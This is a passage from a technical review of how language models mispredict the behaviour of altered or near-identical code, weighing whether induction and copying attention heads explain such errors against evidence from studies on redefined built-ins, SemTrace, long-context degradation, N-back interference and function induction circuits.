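In the changed programs, the model has to notice an unusual operator by itself. In an older test, the prompt states the change outright. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python lets a programmer swap the names of built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
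```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` returns the length, so the body should be `len(print(x))`. The researchers took 1,000 real functions from GitHub, put a swap of this kind before each one, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the original body and the corrected one. Every model assigned the original body a higher probability every time.

In some model families, the preference for the wrong body grew with model size. The trend was clearest in the first GPT-3 models, where each larger model was more confident in the wrong answer. Meta's OPT models showed a similar trend, though not at every step up in size. CodeGen models, which are trained on code, stayed about the same, and the two Codex models improved slightly with size. The researchers also asked chat models to pick the correct one of two programs. Anthropic's models of the time did so in 10 to 18% of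 cases, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in less than 4%.

Prompt copying explains this result poorly. The line with the swap contains both names twice, so a head that makes tokens from the prompt more likely should do so for both. The order in `print_len` might make `print` slightly more likely, but training data gives far stronger support, since `print(len(x))` is very common code and `len(print(x))` almost never occurs.

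However, the test shows only which body a model rates as more likely after the swap, not how much the swap changed their relative probability. The redefinition could make the familiar body less likely than before and still leave it more likely than the alternative.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, added the missing control, using ordinary words instead of code. The design follows the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest" and the familiar one is "hospital". In the control prompt, a word with weak associations, such as "class", takes the place of "doctor", while the two possible answers stay the same. Wang compares the two prompts with

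S = log P(right answer) − log P(familiar answer)

interference = S(control prompt) − S(prompt with the familiar word)

In one small model, S was about 16.8 in the control with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The familiar meaning lowered S by almost 9 nats, but the right answer, "forest", was still about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

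Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats across all 11 open models. It was greater where the familiar association was stronger, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite, as in "small" meaning "big". In contrast to the 2023 results, larger models showed less interference once Wang controlled for other differences. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

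Wang also used activation patching on the opposites, in five models with one to two billion parameters. Replacing the internal values at three places (the defined word, its new meaning and the later mention of the word) with values from the control prompt restored nearly all of the lost margin. When the values at the new meaning came from an unrelated example instead, the familiar answer's logit still fell, but the right answer's logit fell much further. The model therefore needs information about the right answer from the definition in the prompt, because weakening the familiar answer is not enough.

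Here the wrong answer comes from training and the right one comes from retrieving a word from the prompt, so copying helps, whereas the usual worry is that it causes errors. Wang did not examine individual attention heads, but if copying heads contribute to that retrieval, disabling them would make the familiar answer more likely. The same could hold for the `slice` function, where the model has to use the `>` in the prompt to avoid the usual result.

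### Changed problem statements

Familiar solutions also affect the code that models write. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered the descriptions of 50 LeetCode problems and ran the models' code on the original problems' tests. If the code passes, the model has probably reproduced the known solution.

In one series, a language model repeatedly changed a single word to create a different task, for example "max" to "min". The code still passed the original tests in 46% of cases. A pass is not always an error, since the old tests may happen to fit some of the new tasks. The code in the other 54% was not necessarily correct for the new task, because code can be wrong for both.

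The function's name clearly affected the pass rate. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with the neutral `solved`, the pass rate after one-word changes fell from 46% to 34%. In another series they deleted more and more of the description, up to 90% by their count. The pass rate stayed around 85% with the original name and was 65% without it. A model that can solve a problem with most of the description missing must be drawing on what it learned in training.

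Reasoning did not help in these tests. Three reasoning models, which the researchers ran only with neutral names, returned to the known solution about as often as ordinary models after a one-word change, and slightly more often when an obscure technical term replaced a common word. Yang and colleagues' reasoning models almost never reverted, but the tasks are not comparable. Predicting an output requires following every step of the given code, whereas a model that reads a description with one odd word can assume that the author meant the well-known problem.

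### Consistency across variants

Models can solve one version of a problem and fail on the next even when the problem has no well-known original. For *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 programming tasks with blanks for values, working from scratch so that no close match would be online. One task asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the positions vary from question to question. All 22 models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved some tasks for certain values but not for others. A memorised program is a less likely cause of these errors, so an error on one of several near-identical questions is not in itself a sign of reversion.

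Models have become much more reliable since then, but they still make occasional errors on easy variants. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), three members of each family vary the wording, objects or layout of the first. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

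Most of that difference could arise without a special weakness with variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each question, gets four in a row right in about 89% of cases. The exam also doesn't test code, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. It shows that current models are not perfectly consistent, but it is weak evidence of whether they would give the usual output for a changed binary search. The newest models in the tests of output prediction date from late 2025, and the reasoning models had almost stopped making that error by early 2025, at least on short programs.

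### Could a match in the prompt trigger the memory?

A defender of the induction-head explanation could reply that a match in the prompt triggers recall of an answer learned in training. In Yang and colleagues' prompts, the function's name occurs twice, in the definition and in the call. At the second `slice`, an induction head would attend to what followed the first one. Later layers could use information from there to recognise the function and recall what it usually returns. This is a weaker claim than saying that induction heads copy the answer, since the `30` would still come from training, but it would give them a part in the error.

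Ismailov and Asanova's results make it plausible that a familiar name encourages recall. They do not show that recall requires a match between two places in the prompt, since a name can be familiar at its first occurrence, before there is anything to match. Wang notes that other researchers have found attention heads that promote memorised answers to factual questions. However, a head that does this without finding an earlier occurrence in the prompt is not an induction head.

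A simple test would keep the name `slice` in the code but ask what "the function above" returns for a given list, without repeating `slice` or the names of its arguments in the question. If a model reverted to the familiar program just as often, matching on those names could not be the trigger. Replacing `slice` with a neutral name in both the code and the question would then show how much the name matters.

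For a more direct test, an experimenter would need a model that reverts when it answers immediately, and would measure how far it favours the usual answer at the point where the two answers differ:

m = logit of `30` − logit of `40`

If the induction heads trigger the recall, disabling them should lower m, and should lower it much less when the function has a neutral name. If m rises instead, the heads were helping the model use the code in the prompt.

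Activation patching could test whether the induction heads carry the function's identity. Suppose a second prompt contains the same code under the name `reverse`, which suggests an answer that begins with `50`. If the heads carry the identity, patching their output from that run into the run with `slice` should raise the logit of `50` relative to that of `30`. If it doesn't, the heads probably do not pass on which familiar function the model has recognised.

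## Reproducing a function correctly but mispredicting what it returns

A model can mispredict a function's output even when there is no familiar program to lead it to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-Coder got more than half of the random programs wrong, although it had learned no usual version of them. Such errors arise while the model processes the code in the prompt, so copying could contribute to them.

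Štorek and colleagues studied these errors by comparing lexical recall (reproducing code word for word) with semantic recall (using the code to work out what it does when run). If the prompt contains quicksort, a well-known sorting algorithm, a model shows lexical recall by writing the function out again. It shows semantic recall by following the function's steps to get the sorted list. But a model that recognises quicksort can sort the list without following those steps, so Štorek and colleagues built a test, SemTrace, from functions that a model can't recognise.

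### Finding a constant and using it

In the example they give, a function `f(x)` creates a list `arr` of four zeros, replaces the zeros one at a time and returns the list. The table shows the assignments in the order of the code:

| Assignment | Entry for the input 81 |
|---|---|
| `arr[0] = x - 43` | 38 |
| `arr[2] = x - 65` | 16 |
| `arr[1] = x + 88` | 169 |
| `arr[3] = x - 74` | 7 |

The function therefore returns `[38, 169, 16, 7]`. All SemTrace functions share this template but differ in the number of assignments (four to ten), the order of the lines, and the constants (−100 to 99). Someone who knew the template but not the constants would guess even a four-entry list correctly less than once in a billion attempts.

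To get the first entry, a model has to find the line for `arr[0]`, read the sign and the constant, substitute 81 for `x`, and subtract. Copying could supply the constant but not the result, as in the earlier list function.

A wrong first entry can hint at which step failed:

| First entry | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The model copied the constant and did nothing with it |
| 16, 169 or 7 | It used the constant from another line |
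| 124 | It added 43 instead of subtracting it |
| 48 | It forgot to borrow in the subtraction |

The answer has to follow the order of the indices, which differs from the order of the lines. A model that continued from one line to the next, as an induction head would when repeating a passage, would answer `[38, 16, 169, 7]`. Štorek and colleagues counted the correct entries but did not sort the wrong ones by cause, so their results don't show how common each of these errors is.

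### Accuracy in the middle of a long prompt

Štorek and colleagues tested whether lexical and semantic recall decline in the same way when a function is hard to retrieve from the prompt. They placed each function at 11 evenly spaced positions among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated Python functions. The resulting prompts were about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. They tested ten models, and their main results come from the six larger ones. The newest of these, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

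The models had to reproduce functions from CRUXEval, the benchmark of 800 short Python functions, then predict the outputs of those functions and, finally, of 800 SemTrace functions. For the predictions, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, up to the equals sign after the function call, so the model had to answer at once, without working through the code in writing.

Without any surrounding functions, the percentages of correct predictions were as follows:

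| Model | CRUXEval | SemTrace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.00 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 54.00 | 96.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.75 | 87.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 61.75 | 85.25 |
| Codestral 22B | 50.38 | 23.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.87 | 12.25 |

In long prompts, the six models reproduced over 95% of the functions correctly wherever the function appeared. The median drop in accuracy from a model's best position to its worst was 2.39% for reproducing functions, 53.36% for predicting CRUXEval outputs, and 92.73% for SemTrace. Accuracy on CRUXEval was lowest when the function came 60 to 80% of the way through the code.

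These drops are relative to each model's best result at the same prompt length, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Codestral and Gemma fell to zero on SemTrace, but they had got only 23% and 12% right when the function was alone in the prompt. Qwen's drop of 91.38% with 80 surrounding functions was a loss of 53 percentage points, so its accuracy must have fallen from about 58% to about 5%. Qwen got 85% right with no other functions in the prompt, so adding the 80 functions lowered its accuracy by about 27 points even at its best position.

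SemTrace also magnifies small losses because every entry in the list has to be right. Suppose a model gets each entry of a seven-entry list right 98% of the time at the edge of the prompt and 70% of the time in the middle. It would get the whole list right in 87% of cases at the edge (0.98⁷) and 8% in the middle (0.7⁷), a relative drop of about 90%, although accuracy per entry fell by less than a third. The actual scores per entry declined more smoothly than those for whole lists. This effect can account for part of the gap between SemTrace and CRUXEval. It can't account for the gap between predicting and reproducing, because a single wrong token also makes a reproduced function count as a failure.

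GPT-4.1 was an exception, getting nearly all SemTrace functions right at every position, though its accuracy on CRUXEval still varied with position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised sums of two-digit numbers and only had to find the constants and recall their sum. When they repeated the test with longer numbers and 80 surrounding functions, GPT-4.1 remained almost perfect with three digits. With four, its accuracy in the middle was up to 31 percentage points lower, and with six, its accuracy fell up to 43% below its best.

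Position therefore also affects GPT-4.1 once the sums are hard enough, but memorisation is not the only possible reason. There are about 20,000 combinations of a two-digit input and a SemTrace constant, and about two million when both can have three digits. GPT-4.1 made hardly any errors on them, though that is a lot to memorise. Tokenisation may also matter, because OpenAI's published tokenizers put up to three digits into one token. A four-digit constant therefore takes two tokens, and the model has to find both and combine them.

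### The line-removal test

Štorek and colleagues explain the smaller drop on CRUXEval by the fact that models can often guess the outputs of its functions. To measure this, they removed lines from the functions in every possible combination, leaving only the signature in place. This gave them 71,994 incomplete functions. They then checked how often a model still gave the output of the complete function. For a function C and its incomplete versions C′, they define

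sensitivity(C) = average over all C′ of (R(C) − R(C′)) / (R(C) + ε)

R is the model's accuracy, always measured against the output of the complete function, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model gets the complete function right and gives the same output for four of ten incomplete versions, the sensitivity is about 0.6. A value near 1 means the task requires nearly all of the code.

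The Python interpreter was the baseline because it can only run the lines it is given. Its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when one line was removed, but not to zero, presumably because some lines have no effect for a particular input. With more than 20% of the lines missing, its accuracy was close to zero. The language models' accuracy declined much more slowly. With half of the lines missing, they had lost 59.74% of their accuracy, so they still produced about two fifths as many correct outputs as with the complete code. The larger models were somewhat more sensitive to missing lines than the smaller ones.

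Štorek and colleagues conclude that a model that gives the right output without the necessary code is applying patterns learned in training. As with reversion, an induction head could not have copied such an answer from the prompt. But some of these answers may be sensible repairs. If a function converts a text to capital letters and its last line, `return result`, is missing, Python returns nothing. A model that answers with the capitalised text has read all the remaining code and filled in an obvious gap. The prompt specified the result of the code as given, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", but it is still harsh to judge such answers by the interpreter's output.

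This kind of guessing does not work for SemTrace. Without its first assignment, the example returns 0 as its first entry, and the missing constant, 43, cannot be inferred from the other lines.

### Why reproducing the function was so easy

The contrast between reproducing a function and predicting its output suggests that the models found the function every time and failed afterwards. Štorek and colleagues draw this conclusion, but their experiment only partly supports it, because the models had much better help finding the function when they had to reproduce it.

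In that task, every line of code in the prompt began with a random key of six hexadecimal digits, and the model had to reproduce a function given the keys of its first and last lines. This setup is nearly ideal for prefix matching. With almost 17 million possible keys, two lines will hardly ever share one by chance, so even lines as similar as those in `reset` are easy to tell apart. The prediction tasks had no keys, and the model had to find the function by its name, `f`. Some wrong predictions could still come from failing to find the right place. The researchers also measured reproduction only for the CRUXEval functions, so it is unknown how reliably the models could have reproduced a SemTrace function.

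In an earlier version of *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models struggled to reproduce a single line from its key but did well on whole functions. Copying guided by the preceding text would explain why a longer passage isn't harder, because the model has to search only once and every line it then copies extends the match. But a single line also takes only one search, so this doesn't explain why whole functions were easier. They may have been easier because the question named two keys for a function and only one for a line. The key of a function's first line is also always followed by `def`, so there are fewer places the model could confuse with the right one.

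Štorek and colleagues did not examine attention heads or mention induction heads. Other work connects induction heads to lexical recall. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj and colleagues (2026) disabled the heads with high induction scores and found that the models became worse at reproducing items in their original order (serial recall). Their models also retrieved passages from the middle of the prompt least reliably. The larger models in Štorek and colleagues' test did not have this problem, perhaps because of the keys.

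### Subtractions without a result

Some models answered `81 - 43` instead of `38`, although the prompt prohibited unsimplified expressions. Štorek and colleagues counted these answers as correct because the two are equal in Python. Gemma and Llama models gave such answers much more often when the function was near the middle of the prompt. The researchers suggest that the models were using lexical recall to get around the limits of their semantic recall, but they did not test this.

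Copying could supply most of the tokens in such an answer, since `81` is in the call and `- 43` is in the function. But a head that matched only literal text would not join them, because in the prompt `81` is followed by a closing bracket and `- 43` follows `x`. The head, or something before it, has to treat 81 as the value of `x`. The model also needs the index to choose between `43`, `65` and `74` after the minus sign. A complete answer, `[81 - 43, 81 + 88, 81 - 65, 81 - 74]`, would also have the constants in a different order from the code. So even here the model must have followed part of the function's logic, and the answer lacks only the arithmetic.

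An unfinished subtraction shows that the model found the right constant. If these answers become more common in the middle of the prompt, the arithmetic must sometimes fail, or fail to start, at positions where the model still reads the line correctly. A useful test would be to prevent the model from writing the minus sign and see whether it then gives wrong numbers for the same functions.

The experiment provides limited evidence about confusion between near-identical functions. The SemTrace functions closely resemble each other, but each prompt contained only one of them, surrounded by unrelated functions. Štorek and colleagues expect that related functions would make the results worse. To test this, one could add a function `g` that is identical to `f` except that its first assignment is `x - 47`. If a model then gave 34 as the first entry of `f(81)`, it would have used the constant from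 the wrong function, and changing the 47 should change the error accordingly.

### Errors without other text to copy from

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, more closely compared finding information with using it. They put the information needed to solve a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and question from the same problem, and counted any deviation as a failure.

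Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly in prompts of 30,000 tokens, as many as in short prompts, but answered them with 24.2% lower accuracy. In another task, which closely resembles SemTrace, the prompt lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add up three of them. Within about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on these sums fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its score for exact recitation fell by 8%. For Mistral 7B, another small model, recitation of a set of programming problems improved as prompts got longer, while the share of correct programs kept falling.

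Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, and in another experiment masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could not attend to them. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. An attention head can't copy from a token it can't attend to, so copying from the filler text did not cause these errors. In the sums, however, a head could still copy the value of a wrong variable, because the other 47 remained visible.

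In one of their examples, a model failed even after reciting the information it needed. It had to find x3 from three statements: x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it listed the conditions correctly and worked out that x2 equals 100, but then concluded that it could not solve the problem because it did not have the value of x2.

The effect depends on the model. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors adding up the variables, even with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, although GPT-4o lost about seven percentage points on a set of maths problems. Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy that uses copying. They had the model recite the relevant passage and then put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a set of long-input tests.

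### Attending to the right item and misreading it

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, October 2026) showed that errors similar to using the constant 65 instead of 43 can occur even when attention is in the right place. So the obvious explanation for such an error, that a head attended to the wrong line, may not be correct. The study used the N-back task, a working memory test from psychology. The model reads a list of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, called the target. Some letters are lures, which match an earlier letter at the wrong distance, such as three places back when N is 2.

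Gong tested 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong used activation patching on pairs of lists that differed only in the target letter to find the heads that mattered most for the answer, then looked at where these heads attended when a model missed a real match. In the median model, they attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target in only 16% of the misses for N = 2, 7% for N = 3 and 8% for N = 4. In 41 to 57% of the misses, the heads attended to the target but their output pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43%, their output pointed to the right answer, but the later layers did not preserve it.

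To test what causes these errors, Gong changed the models' internal values and measured d′, which is 0 for a model that cannot distinguish matches from other letters and rises as it gets better at this:

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Concentrate the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letter stands on every line except the target's | +0.60 |
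| Remove random information of the same extent | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |

Concentrating attention helped less than it should have if the models failed mainly because their attention was spread too widely. Removing the other letters improved the result in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, mostly by reducing false alarms. The content of other items therefore interferes with the decision even when the heads attend mostly to the target.

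Errors on lures were different, because attention was usually off target. When a model mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target in 91 to 96% of cases. Gong argues that a head searching for the current letter should do this, since on these trials the letter is at the lure. The mistake is ignoring the distance. A simple classifier could determine from the models' internal values whether the repeated letter was at the right distance, and for N = 2 it was almost perfect, so the information was available.

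The results for misses are also less clear in the largest model. Qwen2.5-14B attended more to a neighbouring line in 68% of its misses for N = 2 and 51% for N = 3. Yet removing the other letters helped this model more than most, raising d′ from 1.60 to 3.38 for N = 3. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered its d′ by only about 0.2, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models. The heads that Gong watched may not account for most of its performance.

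The study does not show whether any of these heads are induction heads. Each line in the prompt contained a letter followed by its correct answer. An induction head would attend to the answer that followed an earlier occurrence of the current letter, and might then copy that answer. Gong added up the attention to the letter, its answer and the line break, so the total would not distinguish a head that compares letters from one that copies old answers.

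The task uses letters rather than code, but the distinction matters for interpreting errors on SemTrace. If a model answers 16 instead of 38, a head may have attended to the line with `x - 65`, or all the important heads may have attended to `x - 43` and the neighbouring constant interfered later. Prefix matching predicts only the first case. Looking at the attention would help distinguish these cases, and so would removing the information about the other constants, as Gong did with the letters. If removing it changed the answer to 38 even though attention had been on the right line all along, a wrong match could not have been the cause.

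### Answers with written steps

Štorek and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and their reply format would have prevented written reasoning anyway. Written reasoning makes a large difference to accuracy. In *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, the model scored 94.0% on CRUXEval when it first reasoned in ordinary language and 88% when it wrote out the program's state line by line. Both scores were higher than when it had to answer directly.

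After writing out the steps, the model only has to copy four results in the right order to produce the final list. For example, once it has written `arr[0] = 81 - 43 = 38`, the number 38 is in the context. Copying heads can therefore contribute much more to the final list than to an immediate answer, where there are no results to copy.

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the errors that remain. They gave 427 programs from two coding benchmarks to four 2025 reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each program had five ordinary, five extreme and two invalid inputs. The models were right in about 85 to 98% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input.

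The researchers read the written reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine categories. On valid inputs, the models gave 1,424 wrong answers in 17,080 attempts, and 670 of these (47%) were computation errors. Gemini, for example, counted 48 `a`s and 48 `b`s in a list that contained 50 of each. Models misread the input in only 97 cases (7%). The programs were short and each prompt contained only one, so the models had little chance to confuse similar functions. The categories also rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not match their internal computation. But for this kind of task, the figures suggest that reasoning models usually read the values correctly but make mistakes when calculating with them.

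In another 116 cases (8%), the models misreported a result they had already worked out. For example, Gemini reached the correct string `aaayyyaba` but gave `aaayyyaab` as its final answer. At that point it only had to copy the string from its context. A copying failure is therefore a much more plausible explanation here than in the other categories, especially since the string has so few different letters that a short match can lead to the wrong next letter.

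## Attention heads that carry more than the next token

Heads that copy tokens cannot supply the result of a calculation, whether they rely on a short match, a wider context or no match. But researchers have also found heads that pass on a word's meaning, a task or an arithmetic rule, and some of these have "induction" in their names. If these heads count as induction heads, then induction heads might explain errors that literal copying cannot produce.

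### Copying a word or its meaning

The word "windowpane" may be split into three tokens, `window`, `p` and `ane`. An ordinary induction head copies it by attending to each token in turn. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept induction heads, which attend to `ane` before the model has written any part of the word. Models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token, and these heads copy that information.

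To find them, the researchers wrote prompts in which a run of random tokens occurs twice, each time followed by a word such as "waxwing" (`w`, `ax`, `wing`). The second time, the prompt stops after `w`. A comparison prompt has unrelated tokens in place of the first run and its word. The researchers took each head's output at the position just before the second `w` and patched it into the comparison prompt:

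concept score = P(`ax`, with the head's output patched in) − P(`ax`, without it)

A head that carries only the next token would help predict `w`, which the prompt already contains. A gain for `ax` suggests that the head carries more of the word. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest gains were at most a third as big in all four models tested. The heads with the highest concept scores hardly overlapped with those that copy single tokens.

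Disabling Llama-2-7B's concept induction heads made it worse at translating lists of words and giving synonyms, but it copied as well as before. When its token induction heads were disabled instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy random tokens. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

In one example, Llama-3-8B had to copy a Python loop that collects every second element of a list. With 32 token induction heads disabled, it started writing a list comprehension instead, `foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar))`. Feucht and colleagues describe this as copying the code's meaning, but a single snippet doesn't show how often such rewrites preserve what a program does.

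In `total_weight`, a concept induction head could attend to the end of the earlier field's name and make the same field more likely, adding to the error. It might do this even when the spelling changes. If a Python function reads `unit_price` and the model writes a JavaScript version, the head could make `unitPrice` more likely, although the prompt does not contain it.

A model could also make an error on the altered `slice` function, which has `i > start` instead of `i >= start`, if it copied the function by meaning. It might write `lst[start:end]`, which does what the usual function does. Token induction heads would help preserve the unusual operator, so disabling them could cause an error that looks like reversion. Feucht and colleagues did not test altered functions.

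### Inferring a task from examples

After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should write "Cairo", which is not in the prompt. Function-vector heads contribute to such answers by carrying a representation of the task. To identify them, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* averages each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. The researchers then shuffle the answers among the examples, which hides the task, and replace the head's output with the average:

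function-vector score = P(right answer, average inserted) − P(right answer, shuffled examples alone)

One study compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by induction score, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

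This correlation can mislead an experimenter. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy on tasks with examples by more than disabling random heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this difference disappeared when the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. At least in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which was the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

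All the tasks were in natural language, so we can only guess what these heads do in code. Suppose a file contains `total_price`, `total_length` and `total_volume`, and each function sums the field in its name. Function-vector heads that picked up this pattern would correctly favour the token `weight` in `total_weight`. But they could cause an error in a function that breaks the pattern, such as a `total_discount` that should return a negative number. The model might write an ordinary sum of discounts, even though that line occurs nowhere in the file.

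### Passing on a rule

If a prompt contains 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model that continues the pattern completes 3+3= with 7, while one that adds correctly writes 6. An ordinary induction head would attend to the tokens after the earlier equals signs and favour 3 or 5.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six open models up to 32 examples of such sums. All six learned to add one and did better with more examples. The right answer never appeared among the examples, so copying could not explain the results.

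The researchers then traced the circuit in Gemma-2 9B by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They compared off-by-one sums with ordinary ones and found three groups of heads, which they interpret as follows:

1. At the first equals sign, the early layers already favour 2, but the next token is 3. Previous-token heads attend from the 3 back to the equals sign and record the discrepancy.
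2. At the last equals sign, function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, as ordinary induction heads would. They write "add one" into the running representation.
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, and the model predicts 7.

These heads pass on the function f(x) = x + 1, whereas an ordinary induction head passes on a constant, such as f(x) = 5, whatever the new sum is.

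The evidence is strongest for the function induction heads. With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these heads with their output on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. Each head contributed only part of the rule. One favoured x + 1, where x is the ordinary answer, another favoured all digits above x, and others made x or x − 1 less likely.

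The same six heads also contributed to adding two, shifting the letters of multiple-choice answers, a simple cipher and addition in base 8. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50 rather than 48, but sums without a carry look the same as in base 10. The model made the right adjustment in only 14 to 16% of the sums that needed one, and changed 7% of those that didn't. It had partly learned the shift but not the condition for applying it, which is a serious limitation for code because near-identical functions often differ in a condition.

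Function induction could still cause an error if a prompt contains results from an earlier version of a function:

```python
assert f(4) == 5
assert f(7) == 8

def f(x):
    return x + 2      # used to be x + 1

assert f(11) ==
```

The new function returns 13. A token induction head might favour 5 or 8, while a function induction head might favour 12, which the old function would have returned. An answer of 12 would look like reversion, but the rule would come from the prompt, not training. Ye and colleagues tested only shifts. They present their circuit as one case of function induction and don't claim that it works for every function.

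### Heads in models of code

Research on circuits for code has mostly dealt with names and syntax. In 2023, researchers traced how a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. If the arguments are `load`, `size` and `files`, and the documentation has covered the first two, the next name should be `files`. An induction head finds the most recently documented argument. Other heads have recorded which argument comes before each one in the function's first line, and later heads use both to copy the next name. The induction head also acts as a previous-token head in the list of arguments, so its label depends on the part of the prompt.

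Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied closing brackets in CodeLlama-7B. After `print(str(1`, the model should write the single token `))`. After `print(str(str(1`, it should write `)))`. Two heads contributed most to the right answer for the shorter line. Both attend mainly to the innermost open call, but head 0 in layer 30 favours the correct number of brackets, while head 24 in layer 27 always favours two, which helps with the shorter line and hurts with the longer one.

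Head 24 favours two brackets even when there is no earlier line to copy, but an error it causes could easily look like copying. If `print(str(1))` stood just above the longer line and the model ended that line with `))` too, the two endings would match.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined such errors in seven models. In CodeLlama, head 0 alone predicted the right number of brackets almost 100% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the full model. It was the only one of 1,024 heads to reach 70% accuracy for all four numbers of brackets. Many other components raised the logits of wrong numbers along with the right one, and together they could outweigh the reliable heads. Amplifying the most reliable components raised accuracy on brackets from 0% to around 100% in some models. Errors on near-identical lines can therefore arise from interference between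 components, without any copying.

A circuit that resembles induction can also prevent such errors. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python and forced most of their weights to be zero, which made the circuits much smaller. In one task, two programs differ only in whether they begin with `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When `current` appears again, `.add` should follow in the first program and `+=` in the second. One head copies the name `current` onto the token for the set or the string. At the later `current`, another head matches the name and retrieves the variable's type. These steps resemble those of an induction circuit, but they lead the model to continue the near-identical programs differently.

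The work closest to what a program does when run concerns variables that refer to each other. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs, which could contain lines such as these:

```python
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The model gave the correct value of `z` more than 99.9% of the time. By patching in values from a program with a different number in place of the 8, the researchers found that attention heads pass the number along the chain from `b` to `q` to `z`. A literal induction head would instead match the earlier `z` and favour the equals sign after it.

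Earlier in training, the model reached 56% accuracy mainly by giving the number on the first or second line. The final model still used the first-line shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the general mechanism only when needed. A model can therefore get one program right by a shortcut and a near-identical one by following the assignments.

Even here the answer is a number already in the prompt, so the model never has to calculate it. The other circuits involve brackets, argument names and types. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) searches code models for the heads that matter most, but leaves explaining how they work to more detailed studies. None of these studies explains how a model predicts what an ordinary function returns.

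### Training with less reward for copying

Training normally rewards copying because, as in the invented 40-token function, copying helps at far more places than it hurts. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed most of the reward for correct copying and kept the penalty for incorrect copying. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, the loss ignored every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, which was 31.7% of all tokens. In `total_weight`, this would exclude most tokens shared with `total_price`, but the `weight` after the dot would still count because that pair is new.

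This training greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued repeated random sequences in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with a loss that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%. Only one of the 128 heads in the model with less copying ever scored above 80% for prefix matching during training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

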